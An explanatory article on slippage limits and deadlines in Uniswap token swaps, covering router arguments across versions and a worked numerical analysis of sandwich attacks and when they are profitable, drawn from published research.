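# Slippage limits and deadlines in decentralized exchange swaps as bounded approvals

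## What is a token swap, and why can its price change after it is signed?

A token swap exchanges one cryptocurrency token for another through a program on a blockchain, without a broker or a particular buyer. On Ethereum, a public blockchain, these programs are called smart contracts, and they hold tokens and move them by fixed rules. A set of smart contracts that trades tokens this way is called a decentralized exchange. Uniswap is the best-known example.

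A trader signs a swap after seeing a quoted amount, but the contract recalculates that amount when the transaction executes, usually seconds later and occasionally much later. Other people's trades in the meantime can change the price. The signed transaction therefore normally includes a deadline and a minimum output, which is the smallest amount of the bought token the trader will accept. A permission that takes effect only if stated conditions hold at execution is a bounded approval. The price can also change between consent and action when a software agent gets a person's approval for one quote and acts on a later one.

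### The pool and the quote

Uniswap keeps a liquidity pool for each pair of tokens, whereas a stock exchange matches buyers with sellers. The pool is a contract that holds a reserve of both tokens. Anyone can add to the reserves by depositing equal values of the two tokens, and according to Uniswap, these liquidity providers earn the fee on every trade. A trader pays one token into the pool and takes the other out, and a formula alone sets the rate.

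Call the reserves x and y. Leaving the fee aside, a trade must keep the product x × y constant, so paying in some of token X lowers the reserve of Y by just enough to hold the product where it was. The fee f comes off the input first. If the trader sells d of token X, only (1−f)d counts towards the price:

(x + (1−f)d) × (y − output) = x × y

which gives

output = y(1−f)d / (x + (1−f)d)

*Uniswap v2 Core* (Adams, Zinsmeister and Robinson, 2020) describes a version with a 0.30% fee. The whole input, including the fee, goes into the pool, so the product of the pool's two token reserves rises slightly with each trade. That growth is the liquidity providers' income.

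Heimbach and Wattenhofer (2022), in *Eliminating Sandwich Attacks with the Help of Game Theory*, use the example of a pool that holds 100 X and 100 Y and charges a 0.3% fee. A trader wants to sell 10 X. After the fee, the input is 9.97 X, so the output is 100 × 9.97 / 109.97, or 9.066 Y. This is the quote, the amount the trader would receive if the swap executed immediately on the current state of the pool.

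With equal reserves one might have expected 10 Y. The marginal price, meaning the price for a vanishingly small trade before the fee, is simply the ratio of the reserves, here 1 Y per X. But the trader's own order shifts that ratio as it goes through. Afterwards the pool holds 110 X and 90.934 Y, and the marginal price of X has dropped to about 0.827 Y. Of the missing 0.934 Y the fee explains very little, since the same sale with no fee at all would bring 9.091 Y. Nearly all of the shortfall is price impact, the worsening of the price that the trader's own order causes. It depends on how large the order is next to the reserves:

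| Amount sold | Reserves of X and Y | Output | Y received per X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 X | 100 and 100 | 0.987 Y | 0.987 |
| 10 X | 100 and 100 | 9.066 Y | 0.907 |
| 50 X | 100 and 100 | 33.27 Y | 0.665 |
| 10 X | 10,000 and 10,000 | 9.960 Y | 0.996 |

Price impact can be expensive, but the quote already includes it, so the trader can see it and decline the swap.

### Signing, and a permission that is easy to confuse with it

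Suppose the trader accepts 9.066 Y. The exchange's website usually prepares the transaction. The trader's wallet, the software that keeps the signing key, then shows it to the trader for approval. Monad's *Transaction lifecycle* describes this sequence for another blockchain that accepts the same wallet calls as Ethereum. Once the trader signs, the wallet sends the transaction to a node, one of the computers that run the network.

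Before requesting a swap, the owner of the tokens often has to give a separate approval. A contract cannot take tokens out of a wallet until the owner grants it a token allowance, which is permission to spend up to a certain number of tokens. *Swap*, a technical walkthrough of Uniswap v2, shows both steps in its example code. The first call approves the router (the contract through which traders reach the pools) to spend the input amount. A separate call then requests the swap and sets its minimum output and deadline.

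Wallets tend to use the word "approve" for both the allowance and the swap. An allowance of 10 X lets the router draw up to 10 X, but it doesn't specify a price or what the user must receive in return. Those terms are all in the second call, the swap itself, so a careful allowance caps how much the router can take but doesn't protect against a bad rate.

### The wait

The node that receives the transaction checks the signature and confirms that the account can cover the value and the largest possible network fee. It then puts the transaction in its mempool, the waiting area for pending transactions, and passes it on to other nodes, as Cyfrin's *The lifecycle of a transaction* explains. The mempool is public, so anyone who runs a node can see that somebody is about to sell 10 X, which pool they will use, and the minimum they will accept.

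How long the transaction waits depends largely on the fee the sender offers. Ethereum measures computation in units of gas, and for each unit the sender pays a base fee, which the protocol sets for every block, plus a tip. *Gas and fees*, a page of Ethereum's documentation, says that a transaction with a low offer "may execute late or not at all". The base fee can rise by as much as 12.5% from one block to the next. If the sender caps the total price per unit at 10% above the current base fee, a single full block can therefore push the base fee above the cap, and the transaction then has to wait until demand falls and the base fee comes back down.

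Wallets can also send transactions to block builders through private channels, which keep pending swaps out of public view. A survey, *SoK* (2026), cites an estimate by Janicot and Vinyas that puts the use of such channels at 80%. A swap sent privately still has to wait, and the pool's price can change before it executes.

### Who chooses the order

Every 12 seconds the protocol selects one validator, a participant who has deposited ether (Ethereum's own currency), to propose the next block. In principle the validator decides which transactions to include and in what order they run. According to *Maximal extractable value (MEV)*, another page of Ethereum's documentation, miners had this power until the network stopped using them. Older papers on the subject therefore refer to miners in the role that validators or builders now have.

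In practice, most validators use a finished block that someone else has built. *Order Flow Exclusivity and Value Extraction Mechanisms* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the process. Searchers look for profit among pending transactions and submit bundles, which are short sequences of transactions in a fixed order. Builders combine these bundles with transactions from the mempool into a complete block and bid to have it included. Intermediaries called relays check the blocks and forward the best bid to the validator, who signs a header before seeing the full contents. By December 2025, more than 92.5% of Ethereum's blocks were produced this way.

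So a builder usually chooses the order of transactions, and there are few builders. Zhang and colleagues report that two of them, Titan and Beaverbuild, held 87.7% of the market in September 2024. Beaverbuild's share has since passed to a newer entrant, BuilderNet, but the market is about as concentrated as before.

A builder orders the transactions in a block to earn the most revenue overall, including direct payments from searchers who want a particular position. Uniswap's *Swaps*, a page of its developer documentation, still describes the order as depending on the fee each transaction offers, which is only a fair first approximation. A transaction that arrives first has no right to execute first. Some searchers use this to place trades before and after someone else's swap, which is called a sandwich attack.

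The sale of blocks on Ethereum currently relies on outside software and trusted relays, but a planned upgrade would bring it inside Ethereum's own rules. Builders would still assemble the transactions, according to *Glamsterdam*, the upgrade's documentation page. In late November, EconoTimes' *Ethereum’s Glamsterdam Upgrade Set for Dec. 15 Hoodi Testnet Activation* (2026) reported a date for a test network but none for the main one.

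### Slippage

Ethereum runs the transactions in a block one after another, each starting from the state the previous one left. The price the trader gets for 10 X therefore depends on how others have used the pool since the quote.

Suppose one other person sells 1 X first. The pool then holds 101 X and 99.013 Y, and by the same formula the trader receives 8.896 Y instead of 9.066 Y. Slippage is the difference between the quoted output and the output received, which here is 0.170 Y, or 1.9% of the quote. The change can also benefit the trader. If the other person had sold 1 Y for X instead, the trader would have received 9.240 Y.

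| What happens before the trader's sale of 10 X | Output | Difference from the quote |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.066 Y | none |
| Someone sells 1 X | 8.896 Y | −0.170 Y |
| Someone sells 1 Y | 9.240 Y | +0.174 Y |

Price impact reduces the amount the trader receives from 10 Y to 9.066 Y, and the trader knows this before signing. Slippage is the further drop to 8.896 Y, which is caused by other people's trades and which nobody could have shown the trader in advance. Uniswap's help page *Price Impact vs Price Slippage* makes the same distinction, but other sources use the terms more loosely. Adams and colleagues wrote in 2020 that traders who had to use two pools "suffer slippage twice", apparently meaning price impact.

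Waiting does not by itself change the price in a pool. In Heimbach and Wattenhofer's model, time advances only when somebody trades, and a swap that waits an hour in an untouched pool gets exactly its quote. In busy pools, the price does change during the wait, because arbitrageurs (traders who profit from price differences between markets) carry outside price changes into the pool. If X becomes about 2.3% cheaper on other exchanges, the most profitable response, network fees aside, is to buy 1 X there and sell it into this pool, which is the trade in the second row of the table. That trade brings the pool's price into line with the outside market before the waiting swap executes, and it involves no attack on anyone.

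### Completely or not at all

In a swap, the router moves 10 X from the wallet to the pool, the pool pays out Y, and the contracts run their checks. Either all of these steps take effect or none do, so the trader can't lose the X without receiving the Y. If a check fails, the transaction reverts, meaning that the network cancels every effect it has had so far, and the trader has the 10 X back.

Uniswap's designers rely heavily on this. The pool's code sends the output tokens first and then tests whether enough has come in. Sending first is safe because a failed test undoes the payment along with everything else. But the test protects the pool and its liquidity providers, not the trader's price. If somebody had sold 100 X just before, the trader's 10 X would bring 2.378 Y, and the test would still pass.

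A revert returns everything except the network fee, which the sender still pays because computers across the network ran the transaction up to the point where it failed. The fee is the gas used multiplied by the sum of the base fee and the tip. A plain transfer of ether uses 21,000 units of gas, so at a base fee of 10 gwei and a tip of 2 gwei (a gwei is a billionth of an ether) it costs 0.000252 ether. A swap uses more gas because it runs more code. 1inch's *What is price impact vs price slippage in DeFi*, a help page from a service that routes swaps across exchanges, gives this as the drawback of a strict limit, since a swap that fails because the price moved too far still costs gas. The fee does not depend on the size of the trade, so it is a larger share of a small one.

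### An approval for later use

The trader approves the swap by signing it, but the swap executes later. At signing, the pool held 100 X and 100 Y, and the trader was quoted 9.066 Y. By execution, a builder has chosen the order of transactions and the reserves may have changed, but nobody asks the trader to approve the new amount. If the trader signed only an instruction to sell 10 X for whatever Y the pool gives, the signature would be valid approval for receiving 8.896 Y, or even 2.378 Y.

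Ethereum's transaction format includes one limit on price changes after signing: the maximum the sender will pay per unit of gas. If the base fee is above that maximum, the transaction cannot execute. The format has no such field for the price of a swap, because the network's rules don't define a good swap. The exchange's contracts have to provide that limit, and the trader has to set it in advance as a number that a contract can compare with the result without further input from the trader.

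## How does a swap transaction encode a minimum output and a deadline?

On Uniswap, the trader's minimum output and deadline are arguments of a function call. The wallet signs a transaction that specifies the router, one of its functions and the arguments. When the transaction executes, the router's code compares the deadline with the block's timestamp and the minimum output with the swap's actual output. The code is easiest to follow in Uniswap v2, which Uniswap still lists as in active use alongside v3 and v4, though it recommends v4 for new projects.

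### The five arguments

The v2 function for selling a fixed amount of one token is `swapExactTokensForTokens`. It takes five arguments, according to Uniswap's *Router02*, the reference page for the v2 router. Suppose the trader who wants to sell 10 X, at a quote of 9.066 Y, will accept 1% less and allows 20 minutes:

| Argument | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| `amountIn` | Amount to sell | 10 X |
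| `amountOutMin` | Minimum output | 8.975 Y |
| `path` | Tokens to trade through, in order | X, Y |
| `to` | Address that receives the output | The trader's wallet |
| `deadline` | Latest block time at which the swap may execute | Time of signing plus 1,200 seconds |

The contract works only in whole numbers. Most tokens divide into 10^18 smaller units, so 8.975 Y is written in the transaction as 8,975,000,000,000,000,000. The deadline is a Unix timestamp, the number of seconds since the start of 1970.

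The path can include more than two tokens. If no pool holds both X and Y, the trader can swap through a third token, and the router uses each pool in turn. The minimum applies only to the last token in the path, so the intermediate amounts can be anything as long as the final amount meets the minimum.

The recipient doesn't have to be the trader. A swap with a tight minimum and a short deadline can still send its whole output to a stranger, so a trader has reason to check the recipient address as well as the price before signing.

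### The checks, in order

The router first compares the deadline with the timestamp of the block that contains the transaction. If the timestamp is later than the deadline, the transaction reverts with the message `UniswapV2Router: EXPIRED`. If the two are equal, the transaction passes this check.

Next, the router reads the pool's current reserves and calculates the output with the same formula that produced the quote. *Uniswap-v2 Contract Walk-Through*, a line-by-line commentary in Ethereum's documentation, explains that the code applies the 0.3% fee without fractions by multiplying the input by 997 and the reserve by 1,000, then rounds the final result down. If that result is below `amountOutMin`, the transaction reverts with `UniswapV2Router: INSUFFICIENT_OUTPUT_AMOUNT`.

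Only then does the router move the 10 X from the trader's wallet to the pool, which is the step that needs the token allowance. It then calls the pool's own swap function with the output it has just computed, and the pool either pays out exactly that amount or reverts. With a minimum of 8.975 Y, the outcome depends on what other people did first:

| What happens before the trader's sale of 10 X | Computed output | Result |
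|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.066 Y | Executes |
| Someone sells 0.5 X | 8.980 Y | Executes |
| Someone sells 1 X | 8.896 Y | Reverts |
| Someone sells 1 Y | 9.240 Y | Executes |

In the last case the trader receives the full 9.240 Y. The minimum determines whether the swap goes through but doesn't affect how much the pool pays.

### Fixing the output instead

Sometimes the trader needs a particular amount of the bought token, for example to repay a loan, which is the case that *Swap* mentions. The v2 function for this is `swapTokensForExactTokens`. It takes an exact output and a maximum input, `amountInMax`, and the router solves the pricing formula for the input:

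input = x × output / ((y − output)(1−f))

For exactly 9 Y from the pool of 100 X and 100 Y, that gives 900 / (91 × 0.997), or 9.920 X. Adding a 1% tolerance to the quote makes the maximum 10.019 X. If somebody sells 1 X first, the same 9 Y requires 10.129 X, and the transaction reverts with `UniswapV2Router: EXCESSIVE_INPUT_AMOUNT`. If the price holds, the router takes only 9.920 X.

According to RareSkills' *Uniswap v2 router code walkthrough*, most people with ordinary wallets will probably prefer swaps with a fixed input, because they can set the token allowance to exactly the amount they are selling. With a fixed output, the allowance has to cover however many tokens the swap ends up taking. Ether needs no allowance, since the trader sends it with the transaction. When someone buys a fixed amount of tokens with ether, the ether sent is the maximum they can spend, and the router refunds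 what is left over.

### Tokens that charge for transfers

Some tokens deduct a fee from every transfer. The ordinary swap function handles them badly because it checks the output the router computed, not the amount the recipient receives.

Suppose Y deducts 2% from each transfer. The router computes an output of 9.066 Y, which is above the minimum of 8.975 Y, and the pool sends that amount. The trader receives only 8.885 Y, which is below the minimum, but the swap does not revert. If X deducts the 2% instead, only 9.8 X of the trader's 10 X reaches the pool. That is too little to pay for 9.066 Y, so the pool's own test fails and the swap reverts.

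The v2 router has a separate function for such tokens, `swapExactTokensForTokensSupportingFeeOnTransferTokens`. It checks the deadline and transfers the input tokens to the pool. It then records the recipient's balance of the bought token and calculates the output from the amount that reached the pool. After the pool sends the output, the router subtracts the old balance from the new one and compares the difference with `amountOutMin`. In the example with a 2% charge on Y, the difference is 8.885 Y, which is below the minimum, so the whole swap reverts.

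This check is a post-condition, meaning a requirement on the result of an action that is tested as part of the action. If the test fails, the action is undone. This kind of check is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the router's prediction. However, a failed swap uses more gas because the tokens have already moved by the time the test runs. The walk-through gives this as a reason not to use the method for every token. An interface also has to account for the transfer fee. It should quote 8.885 Y from the start and set the minimum 1% below that, at 8.796 Y, or the swap will fail even when the price hasn't moved.

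The router offers this variant only for swaps with a fixed input.

### The percentage stays in the interface

Traders usually choose a slippage tolerance, such as 1%, but none of the five arguments is a percentage. The interface does the conversion before the wallet signs:

minimum output = quote × (1 − tolerance) = 9.066 Y × 0.99 = 8.975 Y

The example code in Uniswap's *Trading*, a guide for developers who build swap interfaces, computes the minimum output from a tolerance of 0.50% and sets the deadline by adding 20 minutes to the computer's clock. Only the resulting numbers go into the call to the router.

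The percentage alone would be useless to the contract, because at execution the router has the current reserves but no record of the quote the trader saw earlier. If it computed a fresh quote and allowed 1% below it, the swap would always pass, since the fresh quote and the output come from the same reserves. The limit works only because the trader supplies a minimum based on the earlier quote.

The signed minimum doesn't include the quote or tolerance used to calculate it. A quote of 9.158 Y with a 2% tolerance also gives 8.975 Y, and the contract treats the two swaps alike. The contract also can't check whether the quote was fair. The calculation in *Trading* assumes that the pool's price is fair at the time of the quote, which is usually true because of arbitrage, according to the guide. If someone had already pushed the pool to a bad price, the minimum would be 1% below a bad quote.

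Contracts that trade without a person checking the price also need a way to set the limit. Uniswap's *Implement a Swap* recommends that their developers use a price source outside the pool, and describes the current price as seen by the trader as the best such source.

### Why the limits are in the router

Uniswap v2 divides its contracts into a core and a periphery. The core contains the pools, which hold everyone's tokens, and the periphery contains the router. The core has to be secure, so its designers kept it small and easy to audit, and it checks only whether a trade would cheat the pool. The router holds no tokens between transactions, so Uniswap can publish a better one and ask people to switch. It has done this once, when Router02 replaced the first v2 router, which had problems.

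Anyone can skip the router and call a pool directly, but the pool's swap function has no argument for a minimum output or a deadline. The caller sends in tokens and specifies how much output the pool should send, and the pool checks only that the product of its reserves, after the fee, has not decreased. The pool has an error ending in `INSUFFICIENT_OUTPUT_AMOUNT`, like the router's, but it occurs only when the caller requests no output.

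A direct caller who sends 10 X and requests 8 Y gets 8 Y, even though the pool could have paid 9.066 Y. The other 1.066 Y stays in the pool's reserves. If the caller requests more than the pool can pay, the call reverts. The requested amount therefore acts as a floor, but the caller loses any output above it, which the router would have delivered to the trader.

Someone who calls the pool directly also has no deadline, and risks losing the tokens by sending them in one transaction and calling the pool in another. Between the two transactions, the tokens are an unclaimed surplus that any account can withdraw with the v2 pool's `skim` function. The router avoids this by sending the tokens and calling the pool in one transaction.

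### Uniswap v3 and the price limit

In v3, liquidity providers choose the price range in which their tokens are available. The router's `exactInputSingle` function, which sells tokens through a single pool, still takes both of the trader's limits, as fields named `amountOutMinimum` and `deadline`. It checks the deadline first and fails with "Transaction too old" if the deadline has passed.

A finding on CodeHawks (2025), a platform where reviewers look for flaws in contracts, describes a program that leaves out the deadline. The missing value defaults to zero, which represents a time in 1970, so every swap reverts. A missing minimum also defaults to zero, but then every swap passes the check. Developers will therefore notice a missing deadline at the first test, but may not notice a missing minimum until somebody exploits it.

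In the copy of the router's code at Alchemy, the output check now comes after the swap. The code compares the output with `amountOutMinimum` and reverts with "Too little received" if the output is too low. The check is therefore a post-condition, like the v2 check for tokens with transfer fees, but it uses the amount the pool reports rather than the change in the recipient's balance.

The call has a third limit, `sqrtPriceLimitX96`, encoded as the price's square root multiplied by 2^96. Algebra's *Single swaps*, the documentation of a similar exchange, describes it as a limit on how far the swap may push the pool's price. It applies to the marginal price, whereas the minimum output applies to the swap's total output.

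Suppose a v3 pool had the same liquidity as the example pool, spread over all prices. Selling 10 X would again lower the marginal price to about 0.827 Y, but a price limit of 0.90 Y would stop the sale when the price reached the limit. The trader would have sold 5.43 X for 5.13 Y, leaving 4.57 X unsold. If the trader had also set a minimum output of 8.975 Y, the router would revert the whole swap because 5.13 Y is below the minimum. A price limit is therefore useful to a trader who accepts selling only part of the amount.

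Most callers want to sell their entire input amount, so Uniswap's *Single Swaps* sets the price limit to zero. The router replaces the zero with the most extreme price the pool allows, effectively removing the limit. The Uniswap reference for the v3 router lists the price limit only for swaps through a single pool. Swaps through several pools have only the minimum output (or maximum input) and the deadline.

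A code walkthrough by Cyfrin Updraft, a developer training site, shows that the v3 pool takes a price limit but no minimum output or deadline. The work is therefore split between pool and router much as it is in v2.

### The Universal Router and v4

Uniswap later built a Universal Router that can trade in v2, v3 and v4 pools within one transaction. The caller sends it a list of commands through the `execute` function. According to Uniswap's *Technical Reference*, each v2 or v3 swap command takes its own `amountOutMin` as an input, while a single deadline passed to `execute` covers the whole list.

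The deadline has also become optional. `execute` has two versions, and the one without a deadline never reverts because of the time. An earlier Uniswap router had already dropped the deadline from individual swaps. Its interface file for v2 swaps, *Router token swapping functionality*, describes an input amount, a minimum, a path and a recipient, but no deadline. A developer who switches routers can't assume that a function with the same name still takes both limits.

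When a transaction contains several commands, the trader's protection depends on which command carries the minimum. Suppose a website charges 1% of the output. The swap command sends 9.000 Y to the router, which is above the minimum of 8.975 Y. A second command, `PAY_PORTION`, sends 0.090 Y to the website, and a third, `SWEEP`, sends the remaining 8.910 Y to the trader. The trader therefore receives less than 8.975 Y even though the swap met its minimum. `SWEEP` also has a minimum, and if the interface sets it to 8.975 Y, the whole transaction reverts. Another command, `BALANCE_CHECK_ERC20`, tests whether an address holds at least a given amount of a token. Uniswap's *Universal Router Commands* describes such checks as post-conditions.

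The caller can also set a flag on each command that lets it fail without reverting the rest. If a flagged swap would return less than its minimum output, only that swap reverts, and the router continues with the next command. Tokens meant for the failed swap may still be in the router, so Uniswap advises adding a `SWEEP` to recover them.

In v4, a single contract called the PoolManager runs all pools, and a pool's creator can attach hooks, custom code that runs before or after a swap. The swap parameters in Uniswap's *IV4Router* include `amountOutMinimum` but no deadline, which the caller again passes to `execute`. If the output would be below the minimum, the transaction fails with the error `V4TooLittleReceived`, which includes both the minimum and the amount the swap would have delivered. The Universal Router's error for v2 pools, `V2TooLittleReceived`, includes neither number, and an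 answer on Ethereum Stack Exchange suggests simulating the transaction again to find them.

The example in *Swap* checks the v4 minimum during the swap itself, in the step that collects the output (`TAKE_ALL`), and against the final balance of the contract that made the trade. The last check compares the contract's entire balance with the minimum, without subtracting what was there before, so a contract that already held 9 Y would pass even if it received nothing. The v2 function for tokens with transfer fees avoids this by recording the earlier balance.

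For a long time, the minimum applied only to the final output of a route through several pools, as OpenZeppelin (2024) noted in its audit of the v4 code. Version 2.1.1 of the Universal Router, which Uniswap merged in April 2026, also lets the caller set a price limit for each pool on the route. The overall minimum already caps the trader's total loss, but a limit per pool can block a swap that gets a bad price in one pool and still meets the overall minimum. The limit can also be tighter for pairs whose price barely moves, such as two dollar-backed tokens.

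Two Uniswap documents define this new limit differently. *universal-router-sdk*, the readme for Uniswap's software library, defines it as a maximum price, input divided by output, multiplied by 10^18. *feat* (gretzke, 2026), the developer's description of the change to the contract, defines it as a minimum price, output divided by input, multiplied by 10^36. Unless the library converts the value, the contract would treat a limit of 1.01 written in the readme's format as a minimum price of practically zero. An empty list turns the feature off and leaves only the overall minimum.

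| Router | Minimum output | Deadline | Other price limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| v2 Router02 | Argument of the swap function | Argument of the swap function | None |
| v3 router | Field in the swap's parameters | Field in the swap's parameters | Limit on the pool's marginal price, for single-pool swaps |
| Universal Router, v2 and v3 pools | Input of each swap command | Optional argument of `execute` | Optional price limit per pool, from version 2.1.1 |
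| Universal Router, v4 pools | Swap parameters, and again when collecting the output | Optional argument of `execute` | Optional price limit per pool, from version 2.1.1 |

### The terms of the signed swap

In the v2 example, the trader's signature fixes some terms of the trade exactly and limits others. It does not control anything else, including the trades that other people make just before and after.

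| Part of the trade | Effect of the signature | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Amount sold | Fixed | 10 X |
| Tokens and route | Fixed | X to Y, through their v2 pool |
| Recipient | Fixed | The trader's wallet |
| Output | Open within a limit | 8.975 Y or more |
| Time of execution | Open within a limit | Up to 20 minutes after signing |
| Network fee per unit of gas | Open within a limit | Up to the sender's maximum |
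| Position in the block | Unconstrained | The builder decides |
| Other people's trades before and after | Unconstrained | Any number, of any size |
| Price of Y on other markets at execution | Unconstrained | The contract does not check it |
| Whether the swap executes at all | Unconstrained | It may revert, or never enter a block |

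## How does a sandwich attack exploit a loose minimum?

The trader selling 10 X at a quote of 9.066 Y has signed a minimum of 8.975 Y. The swap will still execute if somebody else trades first and makes the result up to 1% worse. In a sandwich attack, a bot makes that earlier trade on purpose. It buys Y just before the victim does, the victim's order pushes the price of Y up further, and the bot sells its Y right after.

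### From Bancor to Uniswap

The attack is older than Uniswap. Hacking Distributed's *Bancor Is Flawed* (2017) warned that a miner could put its own purchase ahead of a user's on Bancor, an exchange that also set its prices by formula. Bancor let users set a minimum output, called `minReturn`, but anyone could read it in the pending transaction. A miner could therefore size its own order so that the user's trade still met the minimum.

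*Transaction sandwiches*, another early analysis of Bancor, follows the attack to the second trade. If the victim and the attacker each spent 100 ether, the attacker would gain about 0.09 ether. If the attacker spent 100,000 ether instead, the gain would be about 46 ether, and the victim would receive 4,362 tokens instead of about 8,160. Both calculations assume that the victim set practically no minimum.

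An ordinary user could do this too. HackerNoon's *Launching the attack* describes a program of about 150 lines that watched for large pending purchases and offered a higher network fee to get in front of them. Its developer ran it against one trade with about 100 ether, made roughly $150, and gave the money back.

The first example for the formula Uniswap uses comes from *Improving front running resistance of x\*y=k market makers*, by Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2018). It starts with a pool of 10 A and 10 B and no fee. A user wants to sell 1 A, which should bring 0.909 B. A miner sells 1 A first and takes the 0.909 B, so the user gets only 0.758 B. The miner then buys back its 1 A for 0.758 B and keeps 0.152 B, the amount the user lost.

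Two academic papers made this kind of trading a research subject. *Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2019) documented bots that competed for early positions in a block by repeatedly raising the fees they offered. It also coined the term miner-extractable value for what a miner can earn by controlling the order of transactions. The paper measured a simpler kind of trade, in which a bot buys and sells within a single transaction at a guaranteed profit, and put the revenue from such trades at more than $6 million.

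In *High-Frequency Trading on Decentralized On-Chain Exchanges* (2020), Zhou, Qin and colleagues say they were the first to formalize and measure sandwich attacks. They used a bot to attack their own purchases 20 times in a Uniswap pool worth $3.50. In 11 cases all three trades landed in the same block in the right order, in eight the bot's second trade landed in a later block, and one attack failed. They also examined 158 days of Uniswap trades and estimated that 7.4% would have been worth attacking, for a total of about $441,000.

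### The attack step by step

The model of Heimbach and Wattenhofer, whose example pool this is, assumes the worst case for the trader. The bot has unlimited funds, decides the order of the three trades, and pays only the base fee for its transactions. It sells an amount a of token X, and the victim then sells d. With a tolerance s, the bot's trade brings the victim exactly to the minimum when

(x + (1−f)a) × (x + a + (1−f)d) = x × (x + (1−f)d) / (1−s)

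For the victim's 10 X at 1%, this becomes (100 + 0.997a) × (109.97 + a) = 11,108.08, which gives a = 0.529 X. The attack then runs as follows:

| Trade | Reserves of X and Y afterwards |
|---|---|
| None yet | 100 and 100 |
| Bot sells 0.529 X for 0.524 Y | 100.529 and 99.476 |
| Victim sells 10 X for 8.975 Y | 110.529 and 90.500 |
| Bot sells 0.524 Y for 0.635 X | 109.894 and 91.025 |

The bot ends with 0.106 X more than it started with, a 20% return within one block before network fees. It buys when Y costs about 1 X and sells when Y costs about 1.2 X. Almost all of that rise comes from the victim's trade, since the bot's first trade moves the price by only about 1%.

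Suppose the same trader had set a tolerance of 0.1%, for a minimum of 9.057 Y. The bot can put in only 0.0525 X without making the victim's swap fail, and it buys 0.0523 Y. That leaves reserves of 100.052 X and 99.948 Y. The victim's trade takes them to 110.052 X and 90.891 Y, and the bot then sells its Y for 0.0631 X, leaving 109.989 X and 90.943 Y in the pool. The victim's trade raises the price of Y about as much as before, but the bot has a tenth as much Y to sell, so its profit falls to 0.0106 X.

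The bot loses money if it attacks a much smaller trade. A victim who sells only 0.1 X with a 1% tolerance has a quote of 0.0996 Y and a minimum of 0.0986 Y. To bring the output down to that minimum, the bot has to sell 0.505 X, nearly as much as it needed against the seller of 10 X. It gets 0.501 Y, leaving reserves of 100.505 X and 99.499 Y. After the victim's trade, the reserves are 100.605 X and 99.401 Y. The bot then sells its Y for 0.503 X, which is 0.002 X less than it put in, and the pool ends with 100.102 X and 99.901 Y.

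| Victim's sale | Tolerance | Bot pays | Bot gets back | Bot's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 X | 1% | 0.529 X | 0.635 X | +0.106 X |
| 10 X | 0.1% | 0.0525 X | 0.0631 X | +0.0106 X |
| 0.1 X | 1% | 0.505 X | 0.503 X | −0.002 X |

In the last case the victim's trade raises the price of Y by about 0.2%, which is worth 0.001 X to the bot. But the bot pays the pool's 0.3% fee on each of its two trades, which costs 0.003 X in total.

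### When an attack pays

All three results fit a simple approximation, which holds for small tolerances and leaves out network fees:

bot's profit ≈ s × (d + d²/x − f × x)

The first two terms are the gain from the victim's price impact, and the last is the cost of the two pool fees. This cost grows with the pool because the bot needs an input of roughly half the tolerance times the reserve, whatever the size of the victim's trade. For the sale of 10 X, the bracket is 10 + 1 − 0.3, or 10.7, so a tolerance of 1% gives a profit of about 0.107 X. For the sale of 0.1 X, the bracket is negative, so the attack is unprofitable at any tolerance.

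The bracket turns positive at about d = f × x, which is 0.3 X in this pool, because the victim's trade changes the price by roughly twice its share of the reserve, and that change must exceed the bot's two 0.3% fees. *Price manipulation schemes of new crypto-tokens in decentralized exchanges* (2025) derives the same threshold.

Zhou and colleagues had found the same thing in real pools. In a Uniswap pool with about 7,378 ether, an attack on someone selling ether with a 0.5% slippage tolerance was profitable only if the victim sold more than 24.26 ether. The pool fee alone puts the threshold at 22.1 ether, and their assumed network fee of 0.01 ether accounts for most of the difference. They calculated that an attacker would make 0.08 ether after network fees if the victim sold 40 ether, which matches the approximation.

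A trade that is worth attacking in one pool may therefore be safe in another. In a pool of 10,000 X and 10,000 Y, the threshold is about 30 X, so no bot could profit from attacking a sale of 10 X, even if the trader set no minimum. Zhou, Qin and Gervais (2021), in *A2MM*, use this to design an exchange that splits a trade across several pools, making each part smaller so that some trades fall below the threshold.

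### The best size for the attack

Without a minimum, the bot would put in far more than 0.529 X. Heimbach and Wattenhofer derive the exact amount that is most profitable, which is about 3,390 X for the sale of 10 X. The victim would then receive 0.008 Y, and the bot would make 9.41 X.

The bot can't make more than the 10 X that the victim pays in, and the pool fees come off that. As the bot's input grows, its gain before fees approaches 10 X while its fees keep rising, so beyond some point a larger attack earns slightly less. Profit changes very little around its peak, and with an unlimited input the bot would still make 9.40 X.

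The bot's profit rises with its input up to a peak at 3,390 X, so the bot puts in the most that the victim's minimum allows, 0.529 X. If it put in 0.6 X, the victim's swap would revert. The bot would be left with Y bought at a price it had itself raised, and selling it back would cost 0.0036 X in pool fees.

Heimbach and Wattenhofer show that the bot's best input is the smaller of the amount at which its profit peaks and the amount that pushes the victim's output down to exactly the minimum. If even that input would lose money, the bot doesn't attack.

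The bot's profit peaks before the victim's output falls to the minimum only in unusual cases. Suppose someone sells 0.31 X, just above the threshold, with a tolerance of 10%. The minimum would allow the bot to input up to 5.43 X, but its profit peaks at 2.87 X, so it stops there and the victim gets more than the minimum. Network fees would normally exceed the profit, which is only about 0.0002 X. For any trade clearly worth attacking, the minimum determines the size of the attack unless the trader has set it extremely low.

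Some traders set a very loose minimum. *Price manipulation schemes of new crypto-tokens in decentralized exchanges* records an attack on a buyer of a new token called AIDLE, in a pool that held only 3.32 ether. The victim spent 0.05 ether, which should have bought about 4.5 million tokens. A bot spent 25 ether just before, and the victim received 62,833 tokens, 1.4% of the expected amount, so the victim's minimum can't have been higher than that. The bot made 0.0316 ether, close to the most that anyone could have extracted from the trade. The same study estimates that among new tokens that buyers could resell and that had at least 100 swaps, about 90% had seen at least one sandwich attack. Their pools are usually small, so even small purchases are large enough to attack profitably.

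### Who pays for the profit

In Buterin's example, the miner's profit equals the user's loss. The pool charges no fee and ends with the same reserves it would have had if the miner had never traded, so the profit must have come from the user.

When the pool charges a fee and the bot sells all the Y it bought, the attack leaves the pool with 0.106 X less and 0.091 Y more than an undisturbed sale of 10 X would. The missing X is the bot's profit, and the extra Y is what the victim failed to receive. Heimbach and Wattenhofer prove that the profit can't exceed the loss if one values the loss at the pool's price just after the victim's trade. Here that price is 1.221 X per Y, so the victim's loss is worth 0.111 X, slightly more than the bot's profit of 0.106 X.

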